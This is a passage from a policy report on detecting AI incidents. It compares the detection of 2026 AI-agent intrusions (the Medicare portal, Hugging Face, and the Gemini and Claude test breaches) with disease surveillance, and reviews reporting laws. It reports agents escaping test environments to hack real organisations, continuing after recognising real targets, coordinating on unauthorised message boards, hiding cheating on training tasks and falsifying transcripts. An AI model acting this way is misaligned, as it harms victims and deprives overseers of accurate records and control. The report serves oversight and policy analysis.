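| Someone sees it | The same organisations, each for its own systems | Monitoring software, and staff who can investigate an alert at any hour |
| Someone recognises an AI system | The developer, and to some extent the victim | The model's transcripts, or the means to analyse thousands of actions |
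| Someone identifies the model and developer | Mainly the developer, sometimes with the cloud provider | Records from both sides, to compare with each other |
| Someone judges the severity | The victim for the damage, the developer for the model's behaviour | Access to the affected system and to the transcripts, and time to study both |

A transcript is the developer's record of what a model did in one run, often including the model's written reasoning. Governments seldom have transcripts. A government has its own evidence if an agent enters its systems or if its AI security institute (a public body that tests advanced models) runs the test. Otherwise, it depends on what companies choose to tell it or what investigators can make them hand over.

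A victim's log records what an AI agent did, but often contains little to show which model was behind it. Health ministries don't have this disadvantage, because a blood sample contains the virus itself and any suitably equipped laboratory can identify it.

### One alert and the searches that followed

The table covers the best-documented cases. Services Australia, which runs the Medicare health insurance scheme, is the only government body among their victims.

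| Case | Event | First to notice | Developer knew | Victim knew | Public knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three organisations (Anthropic's Claude models) | From April | Anthropic | 24 July | 27 July (two of the three) | 30 July |
| Three companies (Google's Gemini) | May | Google or its outside tester | By late July | By 18 September | 18 September |
| Medicare statistics portal (OpenAI agent) | 18 June | OpenAI | By 12 August | 11 September (emailed the day before) | 24 September |
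| Hugging Face (OpenAI agents) | 11–13 July | Hugging Face | 20 July | By 13 July | 16 July, and OpenAI's part on 21 July |

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an AI agent system had broken into its systems, and OpenAI (2026) disclosed five days later that its own models were responsible. That led Anthropic to search its records, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six, or about one in 23,500, in which Claude had entered real organisations' systems. The six runs made up three incidents, and Anthropic had found all three by the day after it began searching on 23 July. It had held evidence of the earliest incident since April but had not looked for it.

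Anthropic then told Irregular, the Israeli company whose test environment it had used. Irregular informed the other affected developers in late July, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026). Google, one of those developers, confirmed the Gemini intrusions only after *The Wall Street Journal* reported them (Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm, Google confirms*). OpenAI found the Medicare breach in a review it had begun because of Hugging Face.

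An alert from one victim, Hugging Face, therefore led directly or indirectly to the discovery of most of the other intrusions. OpenAI's own monitoring had raised a separate alarm on 19 July, so OpenAI might have found something anyway. But evidence of the earlier intrusions had been in developers' records for weeks or months by then, and without Hugging Face's alert it could easily have gone unnoticed.

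Public records of AI incidents can appear only after these disclosures. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs an online monitor of AI incidents. Its entry on the Claude intrusions, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), is dated 1 September, a month after Anthropic's announcement and more than four months after the first event.

### The Medicare portal

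The Australian case has the fullest public record, because the government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about it on 23 November. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* summarises them. An OpenAI agent got into the Medicare statistics portal while researching medical spending, between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June in eastern Australia (18 June in the United States). It retrieved public and non-public data, though OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patients' records.

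| Stage | Date reached (Australian time) | Days since previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| The agent enters the portal | 19 June | – |
| OpenAI's security team has documented the breach | By 12 August | Up to 54 |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia | 10 September | At least 29 |
| Staff see the email | 11 September | 1 |
| Staff confirm the vulnerability and take the portal offline | 15 September | 4 |
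| The Prime Minister's office and the AI Safety Institute hear of it | 19 September | 4 |
| The Prime Minister tells the public | 24 September | 5 |

The email arrived 83 days after the breach (84 counting from the American date of the breach to the Australian date of the email). The 7-1-7 target for outbreaks would have allowed OpenAI eight days, seven to detect the breach and one to report it. The Australian side acted fairly quickly once it knew, taking the portal offline five days after the email.

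OpenAI said the delay between discovering the breach and giving notice of it came from "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October that staff had treated the breach as a technical matter and wanted to contact their technical counterparts (KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*). He said he now thought it better to inform people even with partial information. The amended International Health Regulations encourage states to do much the same when they cannot yet complete their assessment of an outbreak.

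OpenAI sent its email to a mailbox where Services Australia collects security tips from the public, although it had better channels available. Australia's Deputy Prime Minister, Richard Marles, had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week earlier, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. By then OpenAI's security team had known of the breach for at least three weeks.

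The documents also show that officials initially treated the breach as an ordinary security flaw. Services Australia rated its impact as low and focused on checking and fixing the portal. On 19 September, an adviser to the responsible minister asked whether the agency had involved the AI Safety Institute, and the agency's security chief said it had not. The adviser suggested doing so because "we will get asked when they were advised". The government's AI specialists therefore heard of the breach nine days after the email, and apparently only because the adviser expected that question.

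At the hearing, Kwon agreed with a suggestion that the breach "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Services Australia also had a growing number of other privacy incidents to deal with. They rose from 3,646 in 2020–21 to 11,413 in 2024–25, and over six years the agency processed only 27% of confirmed data breaches on time, according to an audit that IDM's *Services Australia Privacy Controls Need Work* summarises. The audit covered how the agency handled breaches it already knew about, so it is only indirect evidence about the agency's ability to notice new ones.

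Police were no more likely to find it. The Australian Federal Police told the inquiry that it had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.

OpenAI says its detection has since improved. According to Kwon, the company now monitors models in real time during tests, and an alarm goes off if they use the internet in ways they should not. He said this let the company tell the New South Wales government about another hack within 48 hours. If he is right, most of the earlier delay was avoidable, because the time fell from 83 days to two without needing changes to the victim's systems.

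### What Hugging Face could and could not see

The Hugging Face case is the best evidence that a victim can notice an AI intrusion without help. The company's security team had cut off the agents' network access by 13 July, four and a half days after the first recorded action, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026). Hugging Face explains in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it uses language models to separate security signals from everyday noise, and that a combination of such signals revealed the attack. The agents had moved through its systems over a weekend. Hugging Face afterwards changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches staff within minutes on any day, which suggests that staff had not attended to earlier signals promptly.

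Hugging Face also recognised that it was dealing with an AI, because thousands of small actions across many short-lived environments pointed to automated agents. It used its own AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, which took hours instead of the usual days.

That analysis almost stalled because commercial AI models blocked the requests. Staff had to submit real attack commands to reconstruct the attack, and the models' safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download), and ran it on its own computers. A victim without such computers and the staff to use them would have found this harder.

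Hugging Face still did not know which model had attacked it. In its announcement, it said the attacker might have been a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or an open-weight model. It reported the intrusion to law enforcement, but OpenAI was the one to identify the model.

OpenAI could have found out sooner, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports. OpenAI's technical report on the incident lists the signs:

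- Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, where agents exchanged notes without permission, and saw agents reaching the internet when they should not have.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to a cybersecurity test but advised that they did not need to stop the test.
- On 5 July, another alert led staff to discover that agents had taken control of an internal server. They took it offline, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp the importance of the message board, and tests resumed on 7 July.

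In each case somebody saw a trace and knew that an AI system had left it, but people misjudged how serious it was. A faster monitoring tool would not have fixed this, just as a faster test in Bunia would not have helped while staff believed a negative result ruled out Ebola.

On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, after another internal alert, OpenAI found Hugging Face passwords and similar credentials among files its agents had stored elsewhere. It asked Hugging Face to cancel them and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled some because the attacker had used them (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. Each company had only part of the evidence, so they needed to compare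 records to be sure of the source of the intrusion.

### How often do victims notice?

When two systems look for the same events independently, one can estimate how many each misses. Developers' own reviews found incidents at four organisations that had a chance to notice first and for which details are public: Services Australia and the three that Claude entered. Anthropic could at first reach only two of those three, so prior knowledge is on record for three of the four organisations, and none of them had already noticed the incident.

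If each victim independently notices an intrusion with probability *p*, the chance that all three miss theirs is (1 − *p*)³, which is below 5% only when *p* is above 63%. The three cases are therefore hard to reconcile with a detection rate above about 63%, but they are compatible with any lower rate. The calculation excludes Hugging Face because it found its incident before any developer looked.

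OpenAI could provide the data for a much better estimate. By early October it had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents. If it published how many of those organisations already knew, researchers could estimate the detection probability with some confidence, at least for incidents that developers find. Intrusions that neither the developer nor the affected organisation noticed would still be missing from the data.

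Sometimes a victim's systems detect harmful activity without anyone understanding what caused it. During one test, Claude uploaded a malicious software package to PyPI, a public registry for the programming language Python. PyPI's automatic defences removed the package after about an hour, but by then it had run on 15 real systems. So far as Anthropic's account shows, nobody connected the package with an AI model until Anthropic's review. PyPI blocks harmful software whoever wrote it, so it did not need to know, but a count of AI incidents based on records like these would have missed this one.

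### Judging severity from the outside

The victim of an intrusion can see what the agent took or changed, but usually not whether the model's reasoning had identified the target as a real organisation rather than part of an exercise. Knowing this matters a great deal for predicting what the model will do next. In Anthropic's account, an older model recognised in all four of its runs that it had reached a real company and continued anyway, while a newer research model stopped once it concluded that its target was real. The victims might not have been able to tell this difference from their logs alone.

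Google relied on a similar distinction to explain its silence. It said it considered public disclosure unnecessary because Gemini had stopped by itself each time and had done no harm, according to Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*. That may be right, but outsiders would need the transcripts to check it. There is also a case for disclosing harmless intrusions. Google's happened in May, before the attacks on Medicare and Hugging Face, and disclosing them then might have prompted other developers to search their own records earlier.

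The most detailed outside investigation so far gives an idea of what checking involves. After the Hugging Face attack, two researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, went to OpenAI to investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that they spent six days there over three visits. They studied about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long, and over 70,000 messages and files that agents had exchanged.

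OpenAI at first gave the investigators only about 285 transcripts for the first two visits. When they pointed out the gaps, it supplied many more, and they revised their report substantially. An investigator who accepted the first selection would have reached less reliable conclusions and might not have known it.

The researchers had far too much material to read, so they used AI agents to analyse it, with roughly $400,000 worth of computing that OpenAI provided free. Safeguards got in the way, as they had for Hugging Face, and OpenAI had to switch them off. The agents made mistakes that took time to discover. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also run about 5% of the agents in the attack, and the researchers could not rule out that it had misled them.

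OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered and could remove confidential information from the report. The researchers had no access to the internal model behind most of the attack, and the company's safeguards and its own investigation were outside their remit. They praise OpenAI's openness, and acknowledge that they made some decisions about the text partly to avoid discouraging other companies from inviting investigators. A government inspector with legal powers would not need an invitation, but would still need people who could do this work.

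### Incidents that leave nothing with a victim

All the cases above involved an outside organisation that could in principle have noticed something. Many AI incidents have no such victim.

Some AI incidents happen entirely inside a developer's systems. OpenAI's agents had been using unauthorised message boards since at least May, and models cheated on training tasks and tried to hide it. No hospital, ministry or customer could have detected these incidents. According to The Decoder, METR documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies and wants companies to log them systematically and give independent researchers access to the most serious ones.

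In other cases the evidence is a conversation. If a chatbot helps someone plan a crime that never takes place, the only record may be in the developer's logs and on that person's phone. If the person runs an open-weight model on their own computer, the developer has no logs. An AI system that manipulates a person into a bad decision may leave no evidence that the person would recognise.

An agent that logs in with a genuine password leaves a trace, but the trace can look like an ordinary visit. In two of the three Gemini intrusions, the model had found other companies' login details in public files. A victim would have to notice that a valid user was behaving oddly, which is much harder than noticing signs of forced entry.

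Even the developer's records can be unreliable. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts examined, making them show different commands from the ones the agents had run. All the examples they found were small experiments and easy to spot, but sufficiently skilful tampering might leave no sign in the transcript. Disease surveillance has no real counterpart to this problem, because a virus cannot alter laboratory results.

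### Developers and states

Australia has a digital intelligence agency, a 24-hour security centre at Services Australia, and an AI Safety Institute that opened in early 2026, but none of them found the breach. Better monitoring of the portal might have revealed an intrusion in June, but OpenAI held the transcripts that identified the culprit.

Developers also have far greater means to search. OpenAI says it is spending more than $500,000 a day to have AI models review about 50 petabytes (50,000 terabytes) of records on about 7,000 specialised processors. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026), the review goes back to November 2025. At that rate, 50 days of searching cost as much as the largest single-country grant in the Pandemic Fund's third round. Even a government willing to spend that much could not do the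 search, because it does not have the records.

States are poorly placed to judge a developer's assurance that nothing happened. Anthropic's head of safeguards told the Australian inquiry that the company had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no unauthorised access to Australian government systems. This is much better evidence than silence, but its strength depends on what share of such incidents the search would have caught, and Australia has to rely on Anthropic to estimate that. Anthropic's July review found three hacking incidents, and the company has since disclosed a fourth. The July review covered only cybersecurity tests, so the fourth incident may have fallen outside it.

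When a government tests a model itself, it can watch what the model does and already knows which model it is running, so it does not need to wait for someone to notify it. Wijk and colleagues refer to one such case, an incident report by the UK's AI Security Institute on unsanctioned behaviour by agents during the institute's own cyber testing. This is an exception to developers' advantage in noticing incidents, but a limited one. The main model in the Hugging Face attack was an internal prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so an institute that tests models before their release might never have seen it.

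### Rich states and poor ones

Australia's wealth helped a great deal in responding to the Medicare breach, but not in noticing it. Services Australia had penetration testers (specialists who try to break into systems to find weaknesses) to confirm what OpenAI had reported. The intelligence agency arranged a call with OpenAI's security team in San Francisco. The Prime Minister complained to Altman directly, and a senior executive flew to Sydney to apologise.

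A poor country could expect less of this. It may have nobody who can verify a technical report from a foreign company, and the logs needed to check whether the agent did anything else may no longer exist. It is also a smaller market, so the company has less reason to send an executive. These are inferences, since detailed accounts of such incidents in poor countries are scarce. But they match what happens with outbreaks, where states with weak laboratories depend on samples reaching laboratories elsewhere.

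Many states will learn of AI incidents from public announcements. Thailand's computer emergency team published a notice about the Hugging Face attack on 21 July, five days after the company's own post (ThaiCERT's *Hugging Face, Major Open-Source AI Platform, Hacked by Automated AI Agent* (2026)). That is quick enough to warn local users, but states can learn of incidents this way only when a victim or developer decides to publish. Companies in Australia could still decide for themselves whether to disclose such incidents (Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*).

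Having little that an attacker would want does not protect poor countries either. The agent that entered the Medicare portal was looking for statistics, and the portal was an ageing system, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. Almost every health ministry publishes statistics, and many do so on old software. OpenAI's email waited almost 36 hours in Services Australia's mailbox for security tips, even though the agency checks it every day. If a ministry had no such mailbox, or nobody read it, the same email might have achieved nothing.

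## Duties to report AI incidents and the capacity behind them

The European Union and California require developers of the most capable AI models to report serious incidents, and New York will do so from January 2027. These laws resemble the International Health Regulations' requirement that states report outbreaks, but they have almost no counterpart to the requirement that states build the capacity to detect them.

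### What companies must report

| Rule | Who reports | To whom | Time allowed | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk (presumed above 10²⁵ training operations) | European AI Office | "Without undue delay" | August 2025 |
| EU code of practice | Providers that sign it | European AI Office | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | July 2025 (voluntary) |
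| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants | National authorities, or the AI Office for some providers | 2, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | In practice, probably December 2027 |
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers (above 10²⁶ training operations) | State Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | January 2026 |
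| New York, RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | New York State | 72 hours | January 2027 |

In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) count Article 73 as in force. But an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Until then, the article may have little to apply to.

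Most of the triggers require harm. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* that under SB 53 the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) counts only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. The developer can see the theft but usually not what the thieves do next, so it may never learn that the event has become reportable. One SB 53 trigger, for a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, does not require harm. The International Health Regulations require a report for even a single case of smallpox, without any separate condition of harm.

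The numerical deadlines start when the company learns of the incident, so they do little to speed up detection. In the Medicare case, OpenAI had documented the breach by day 54 and told Services Australia on day 83. A 15-day limit would have required notice by day 69 and a 72-hour limit by day 57, so even the stricter limit would have left more than two-thirds of the delay.

SB 53 would probably not have applied, because nobody died or was injured and nothing published so far suggests that the agent deceived OpenAI. If it had applied, the report would have gone to a California office that has no duty under the law to warn foreign governments.

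### Is anyone obliged to look?

Developers have a few duties that come close to requiring detection. Article 55 requires providers to "keep track of" serious incidents, and the code of practice suggests methods such as following media reports and incident databases, which is event-based surveillance by a company. SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they identify critical safety incidents, and California can fine them for not following what they published. Each company therefore sets its own standard and can more easily comply by setting a modest one.

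Governments have even fewer duties. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, opened for signature in 2024, is the only binding international treaty on AI. It requires parties to give their oversight bodies the necessary powers, expertise and resources, but those bodies oversee compliance with the convention, which concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Schwab and colleagues found that the convention creates no obligation specific to general-purpose AI.

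The closest legal parallel to core capacities is Article 70 of the EU AI Act, which requires member states to give their AI authorities adequate staff, money and equipment, and to report to the Commission every two years on whether these are sufficient. The EU's cybersecurity directive, NIS2, goes further by requiring each member state to have a team that monitors and analyses cyber incidents. A state that complied with both would be better placed to notice an intrusion by an AI agent. But neither law requires states to be able to tell that an AI was responsible, and neither applies outside the EU and its close partners.

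### Twenty governments without a frontier developer

Schwab and colleagues studied jurisdictions that host no frontier developer but have some influence over how AI is used, including Brazil, India, Japan, Kenya, the United Kingdom and the EU. Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers searched official sources using a fixed set of terms and extracted every relevant provision from laws, guidance, strategies and bills. When a completed search found nothing, they recorded a confirmed absence, which distinguishes a government without a rule from one that nobody had examined. Outside experts checked the findings for each jurisdiction.

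They found 27 provisions that impose or recommend some form of incident reporting, against 78 recorded absences. An enforceable duty, they argue, needs a recipient, a trigger, a deadline and a consequence for failing to report. Few of the 27 have all of these:

- Only six set a deadline in hours or days.
- Nineteen state no consequence.
- Three have both a deadline and a consequence. Two of these are EU rules, and the other covers generative AI in Brazil's courts.
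- Outside the EU, none links a defined level of severity to a deadline.

Ten of the twenty jurisdictions have no reporting duty of their own, though EU law binds France and Germany. Outside the EU, no binding rule in force requires providers to report serious AI incidents.

Schwab and colleagues treat a duty without a fixed deadline as one that nobody can breach. This slightly overstates the problem, since a regulator could surely argue that three months was an "undue delay", though it would have to win that argument to establish a breach.

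Some governments collect reports of AI incidents through channels built for other purposes. India's computer emergency team requires notice of certain cyber incidents within six hours, now including AI-assisted attacks. Israel's anti-money-laundering authority asks banks and others to report suspicions involving deepfakes. These channels have an advantage over a new office because they already have staff and people know where to report. But an AI failure that leaks no personal data, interrupts no service and involves no suspicious movement of money may not fit any of them.

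Of the 127 prohibitions on uses, capabilities or outcomes of AI in the survey, 56% do not specify who would detect a violation. Most of the others make the regulated company or agency responsible for monitoring itself. Only about eight, or 6%, name an independent monitor, and it is never an AI institute. No jurisdiction has a body that combines reports from different developers, so nobody is responsible for spotting a failure that shows up only across several models. For disease, district surveillance officers do this job when three clinics each report one unusual case.

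Written rules are an imperfect guide to practice. The survey records no binding law in Japan, but a Japanese expert told the researchers that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey". The survey also excludes the United States and China, where developers train most frontier models. It counts only duties triggered by actual harm, so a country that required reports of near misses alone would appear to have no reporting duty.

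### Would the criteria catch real incidents?

Gomez and colleagues drew up eight criteria, partly modelled on the International Health Regulations, for deciding whether an incident needs international attention once someone has noticed it. They applied the criteria to ten cases and found that five warranted escalation, two warranted an alert to other countries, and three warranted no international response.

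The criteria worked best for sudden, severe events such as a state-sponsored cyberattack, and less well for harm that builds up. At its peak, the chatbot Grok produced about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images of people every hour. A single image might rate 2 or 3 on a five-point severity scale, below the threshold of 4, while the millions together would rate 4 or 5. The case qualified under the framework only because assessors may group incidents with a common cause. SB 53 has no such provision, and the EU AI Act does not put one into operation.

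Other harms have no clear beginning. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, some 500,000 people, show possible signs of conditions such as psychosis or mania. Counting every such conversation as an incident would produce constant alerts, but without any reports nobody would hear of the problem. Gomez and colleagues propose that companies measure a baseline and report an abnormal rise. Annex 1 of the Regulations similarly calls for health workers to notice deaths above the expected level. For the proposal to work, developers would have to agree on what to count, which they have not done.

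The researchers chose the test's ten cases and judged them by their own criteria, and they acknowledge that other assessors might decide differently. All ten cases were already known, so the test cannot show how many incidents go unnoticed. It also isn't independent of the survey of twenty jurisdictions, because two researchers worked on both.

### Monitoring on paper

A third comparison, the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), covers 24 countries, including the United States and China. The conference is an international organisation based in Beijing, and researchers from Renmin University and Cambridge led the work. They used public documents to check 130 yes-or-no facts about each country as of 31 August 2026, then used those facts to place the country in one of five tiers on each of 22 indicators.

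Sixteen of the 24 countries reached the top two tiers for monitoring AI risks, but only six did so for reporting incidents and seven for notifying other countries and holding joint exercises. Countries may also be weak at detecting AI incidents, because even the top tier for monitoring doesn't require a country's monitoring body to have noticed one. A country reaches the second-highest tier if an official body is responsible for monitoring, has published an assessment of AI risks, and either publishes regularly or has issued a warning since 2024.

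Another indicator includes detecting abnormal behaviour by AI systems, but a country can reach the indicator's second-highest tier without detecting any. A government that detected a misbehaving agent but kept no register of AI systems would be placed in the second-lowest tier. The yearly self-assessment under the Regulations has the same flaw.

The World Internet Conference avoids one mistake of the health scores by not averaging its indicators into a national total. It also warns that a "no" means only that researchers found no evidence. High-income countries did better overall, but the sample included only three lower-middle- or low-income countries, so the comparison is weak evidence about the poorest states.

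For many countries, the only record of AI incidents is a public database that volunteers compile from press reports. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, examined two of these databases in 2024. Four named people had submitted almost half of the 657 incidents in one database, mostly from American and British news outlets. In the other, 47% of 905 incidents were in the United States and 2.3% in India. Part of that gap is real, because American companies develop and deploy a great deal of AI. But India had more than a sixth of the world's population, so its true share of AI incidents was probably higher than 2.3%.

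### AI security institutes

Schwab and colleagues found evaluation bodies in eleven of their twenty jurisdictions: Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Germany, India, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Switzerland and the EU. The United States and China also have them. Published budgets are modest. The British institute reported funding of £66 million a year in 2025. Canada announced C$50 million over five years for its institute, and Australia announced A$29.9 million to set one up. The European AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, but many of them do other work. OpenAI's current search of its own records costs $500,000 a day, a rate that would use up the British institute's yearly budget in about six months.

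These institutes can detect what happens in their own tests. In July 2026 the British institute reported 19 unsanctioned actions by AI agents across ten evaluation runs, which is better first-hand evidence than most governments have. But like a good reference laboratory with no authority to request samples, it tests only the models that companies choose to submit. It also cannot order a company to change a model. Of the eleven bodies, only the European AI Office has enforcement powers.

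States without an institute can get tools and training. Singapore publishes its testing methods, and the institutes' international network runs joint tests. Kenya, which is not among the eleven jurisdictions with an evaluation body, was a founding member of that network. In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to found a World AI Cooperation Organization, whose stated purposes include safe AI development. This help can teach a government to test a model, but it does not give the government access to a developer's logs or a way to learn that an agent has entered its health ministry.

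### The health instruments applied to AI

The World Internet Conference proposes common reporting forms, specialist contact points in each country and joint exercises. Gomez and colleagues propose a short list of events that companies must always report. Neither proposes that states owe one another a minimum ability to detect AI incidents, so how the four main health instruments would work for AI must be inferred from their record with outbreaks.

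**Minimum capacities.** The incidents of 2026 suggest a short list. A state would need:

- a contact point that developers can reach at any hour and that brings in AI specialists as well as security staff
- logs of important public systems going back at least six months, since some victims learned of intrusions about three months late
- people who can reconstruct thousands of actions by an agent, using an AI model on their own computers
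- a legal way to obtain the developer's transcripts.

The most likely failure is vagueness, as in Annex 1. Article 70 of the EU AI Act already requires only "adequate" resources. Numerical requirements, such as six months of logs, would make a breach easier to prove, so governments may resist them. Like the Ebola cartridge in Bunia, the list could also be too narrow, because it fits intrusions and would miss a chatbot that manipulates people.

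A government could score itself each year from 1 to 5 on each item. It would probably earn more credit for having documents than for performing well, as governments do in disease surveillance, and an average score would hide the lack of a single essential capacity.

A government can test how well it detects AI incidents by sending a harmless AI agent into its own systems without warning the staff. Health ministries have no equivalent test, because they cannot release Ebola in a remote district to check whether anyone notices. If staff noticed 5 of 20 test intrusions, the estimated detection probability would be 25%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 9% to 49%. That estimate is imprecise, and an agent in a real incident might be harder to spot, but it would still be better evidence of detection than a score of 4 for having a monitoring policy.

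**Outside evaluation.** Visiting experts could run those tests, examine the logs and interview the people who read the alerts. The voluntary health evaluations do not cover 64 of WHO's members, and an AI version would probably attract even fewer governments, because a published list of weak systems would help attackers. Confidential reports would avoid helping attackers but leave neighbouring countries and citizens uninformed. A compromise would be to publish the detection rate but keep the names of the systems secret.

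Evaluators could also visit developers, who hold more of the evidence. Schwab and colleagues cite complaints from independent evaluators that companies give them inconsistent access and only days to work. Evaluators could end up assessing what the company selected, like a team that sees only a ministry's best guidelines.

The 7-1-7 target for detection time should transfer best to AI incidents, because a computer log can date an AI agent's first action to the second, whereas the start date of an outbreak is often a guess. An AI target could limit the days from that action to its discovery, and from discovery to telling the victim.

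As in health, the figure would leave out events that nobody detects. It would also penalise the companies that search hardest. When OpenAI goes through records back to November 2025, each old intrusion it finds adds a delay of months to its average, while a rival that never looks has no such delays to count. Regulators could reduce this problem by reporting incidents found through routine monitoring separately from those found in later searches.

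### Three ways to close the gap

Governments could build detection capacity in every country, pool it internationally, or oblige developers to detect incidents and open their logs. In the Medicare breach, a duty on developers could most directly have shortened the weeks before OpenAI documented the intrusion. Better monitoring by the Australian government might have caught it in June. Otherwise, national capacity could only have saved time in the few days after the email. A pooled system might have warned Australia in advance if Google had reported Gemini's intrusions in May.

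If every state built its own national institute, some 190 of them would compete for the same scarce experts and still not see the decisive evidence, which is in a few companies' records. That is a good argument against giving every country a copy of the British institute, but a much weaker one against basic measures such as keeping logs, reading the security mailbox and knowing whom to call. These cost comparatively little and also help against human hackers. Hugging Face noticed its intruder without any access to OpenAI's records. Someone in the affected country also has to check what the developer reports and repair the damage.

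The European AI Office already pools capacity for 27 countries by receiving reports from providers on their behalf. Most of those countries could not supervise a frontier developer alone. A regional body elsewhere could compare incidents across borders and lend investigators to small states, which would rely on it much as small islands rely on foreign laboratories to test their samples.

Governments may refuse to tell such a body where their systems are weak, particularly if rivals belong to it. Schwab and colleagues cite an analysis from Chatham House, a British think tank, that predicts serious international coordination only after a cross-border AI crisis. But members would not need to share whole logs, because the time and method of an intrusion and the addresses the agent used are often enough to connect two cases. Computer emergency teams already exchange such details. A group of friendly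 neighbouring countries could start without waiting for the United States and China. Members would still learn little about incidents that none of them had noticed, so pooling information works better alongside detection than in place of it.

Duties on developers would address the problem where most of the evidence is. Gomez and colleagues argue for mandatory reporting because developers see most hazards first and have the least incentive to report them. A law could go further than they propose and require developers to look for hazards. It could make them monitor agents in real time, keep transcripts for a fixed period, search them regularly, and warn victims directly. Inspectors could then check a random sample, so that the company would not choose what they saw.

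The most serious worry is privacy. Developers' records include the conversations of hundreds of millions of people, and a government with unrestricted access to them could spy on its critics. This is a strong reason to limit access, but most of the documented intrusions in 2026 happened while companies were testing or training agents, not while customers were using them. Inspectors could begin with the testing and training records and work on the company's premises, as researchers from METR and Redwood did at OpenAI. Access to customers' conversations could require a court order for a particular incident.

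A company that expects a fine for every incident it finds has a reason not to search. India's AI guidelines propose a national incident database in which reporting carries no threat of punishment. A detection law could follow the same principle by excusing companies that promptly report the incidents they find, and fining those that fail to search or report.

Most countries could not enforce an AI incident reporting law themselves. The EU can make demands of American companies because they want to sell there, and South Korea already imposes safety duties on developers above a computing threshold. Countries such as Malawi and Laos lack this leverage. Whether they benefit from incident reports depends on whether California, the EU or another recipient has to pass the warning on, and neither California's SB 53 nor the EU AI Act requires that for countries outside the EU.
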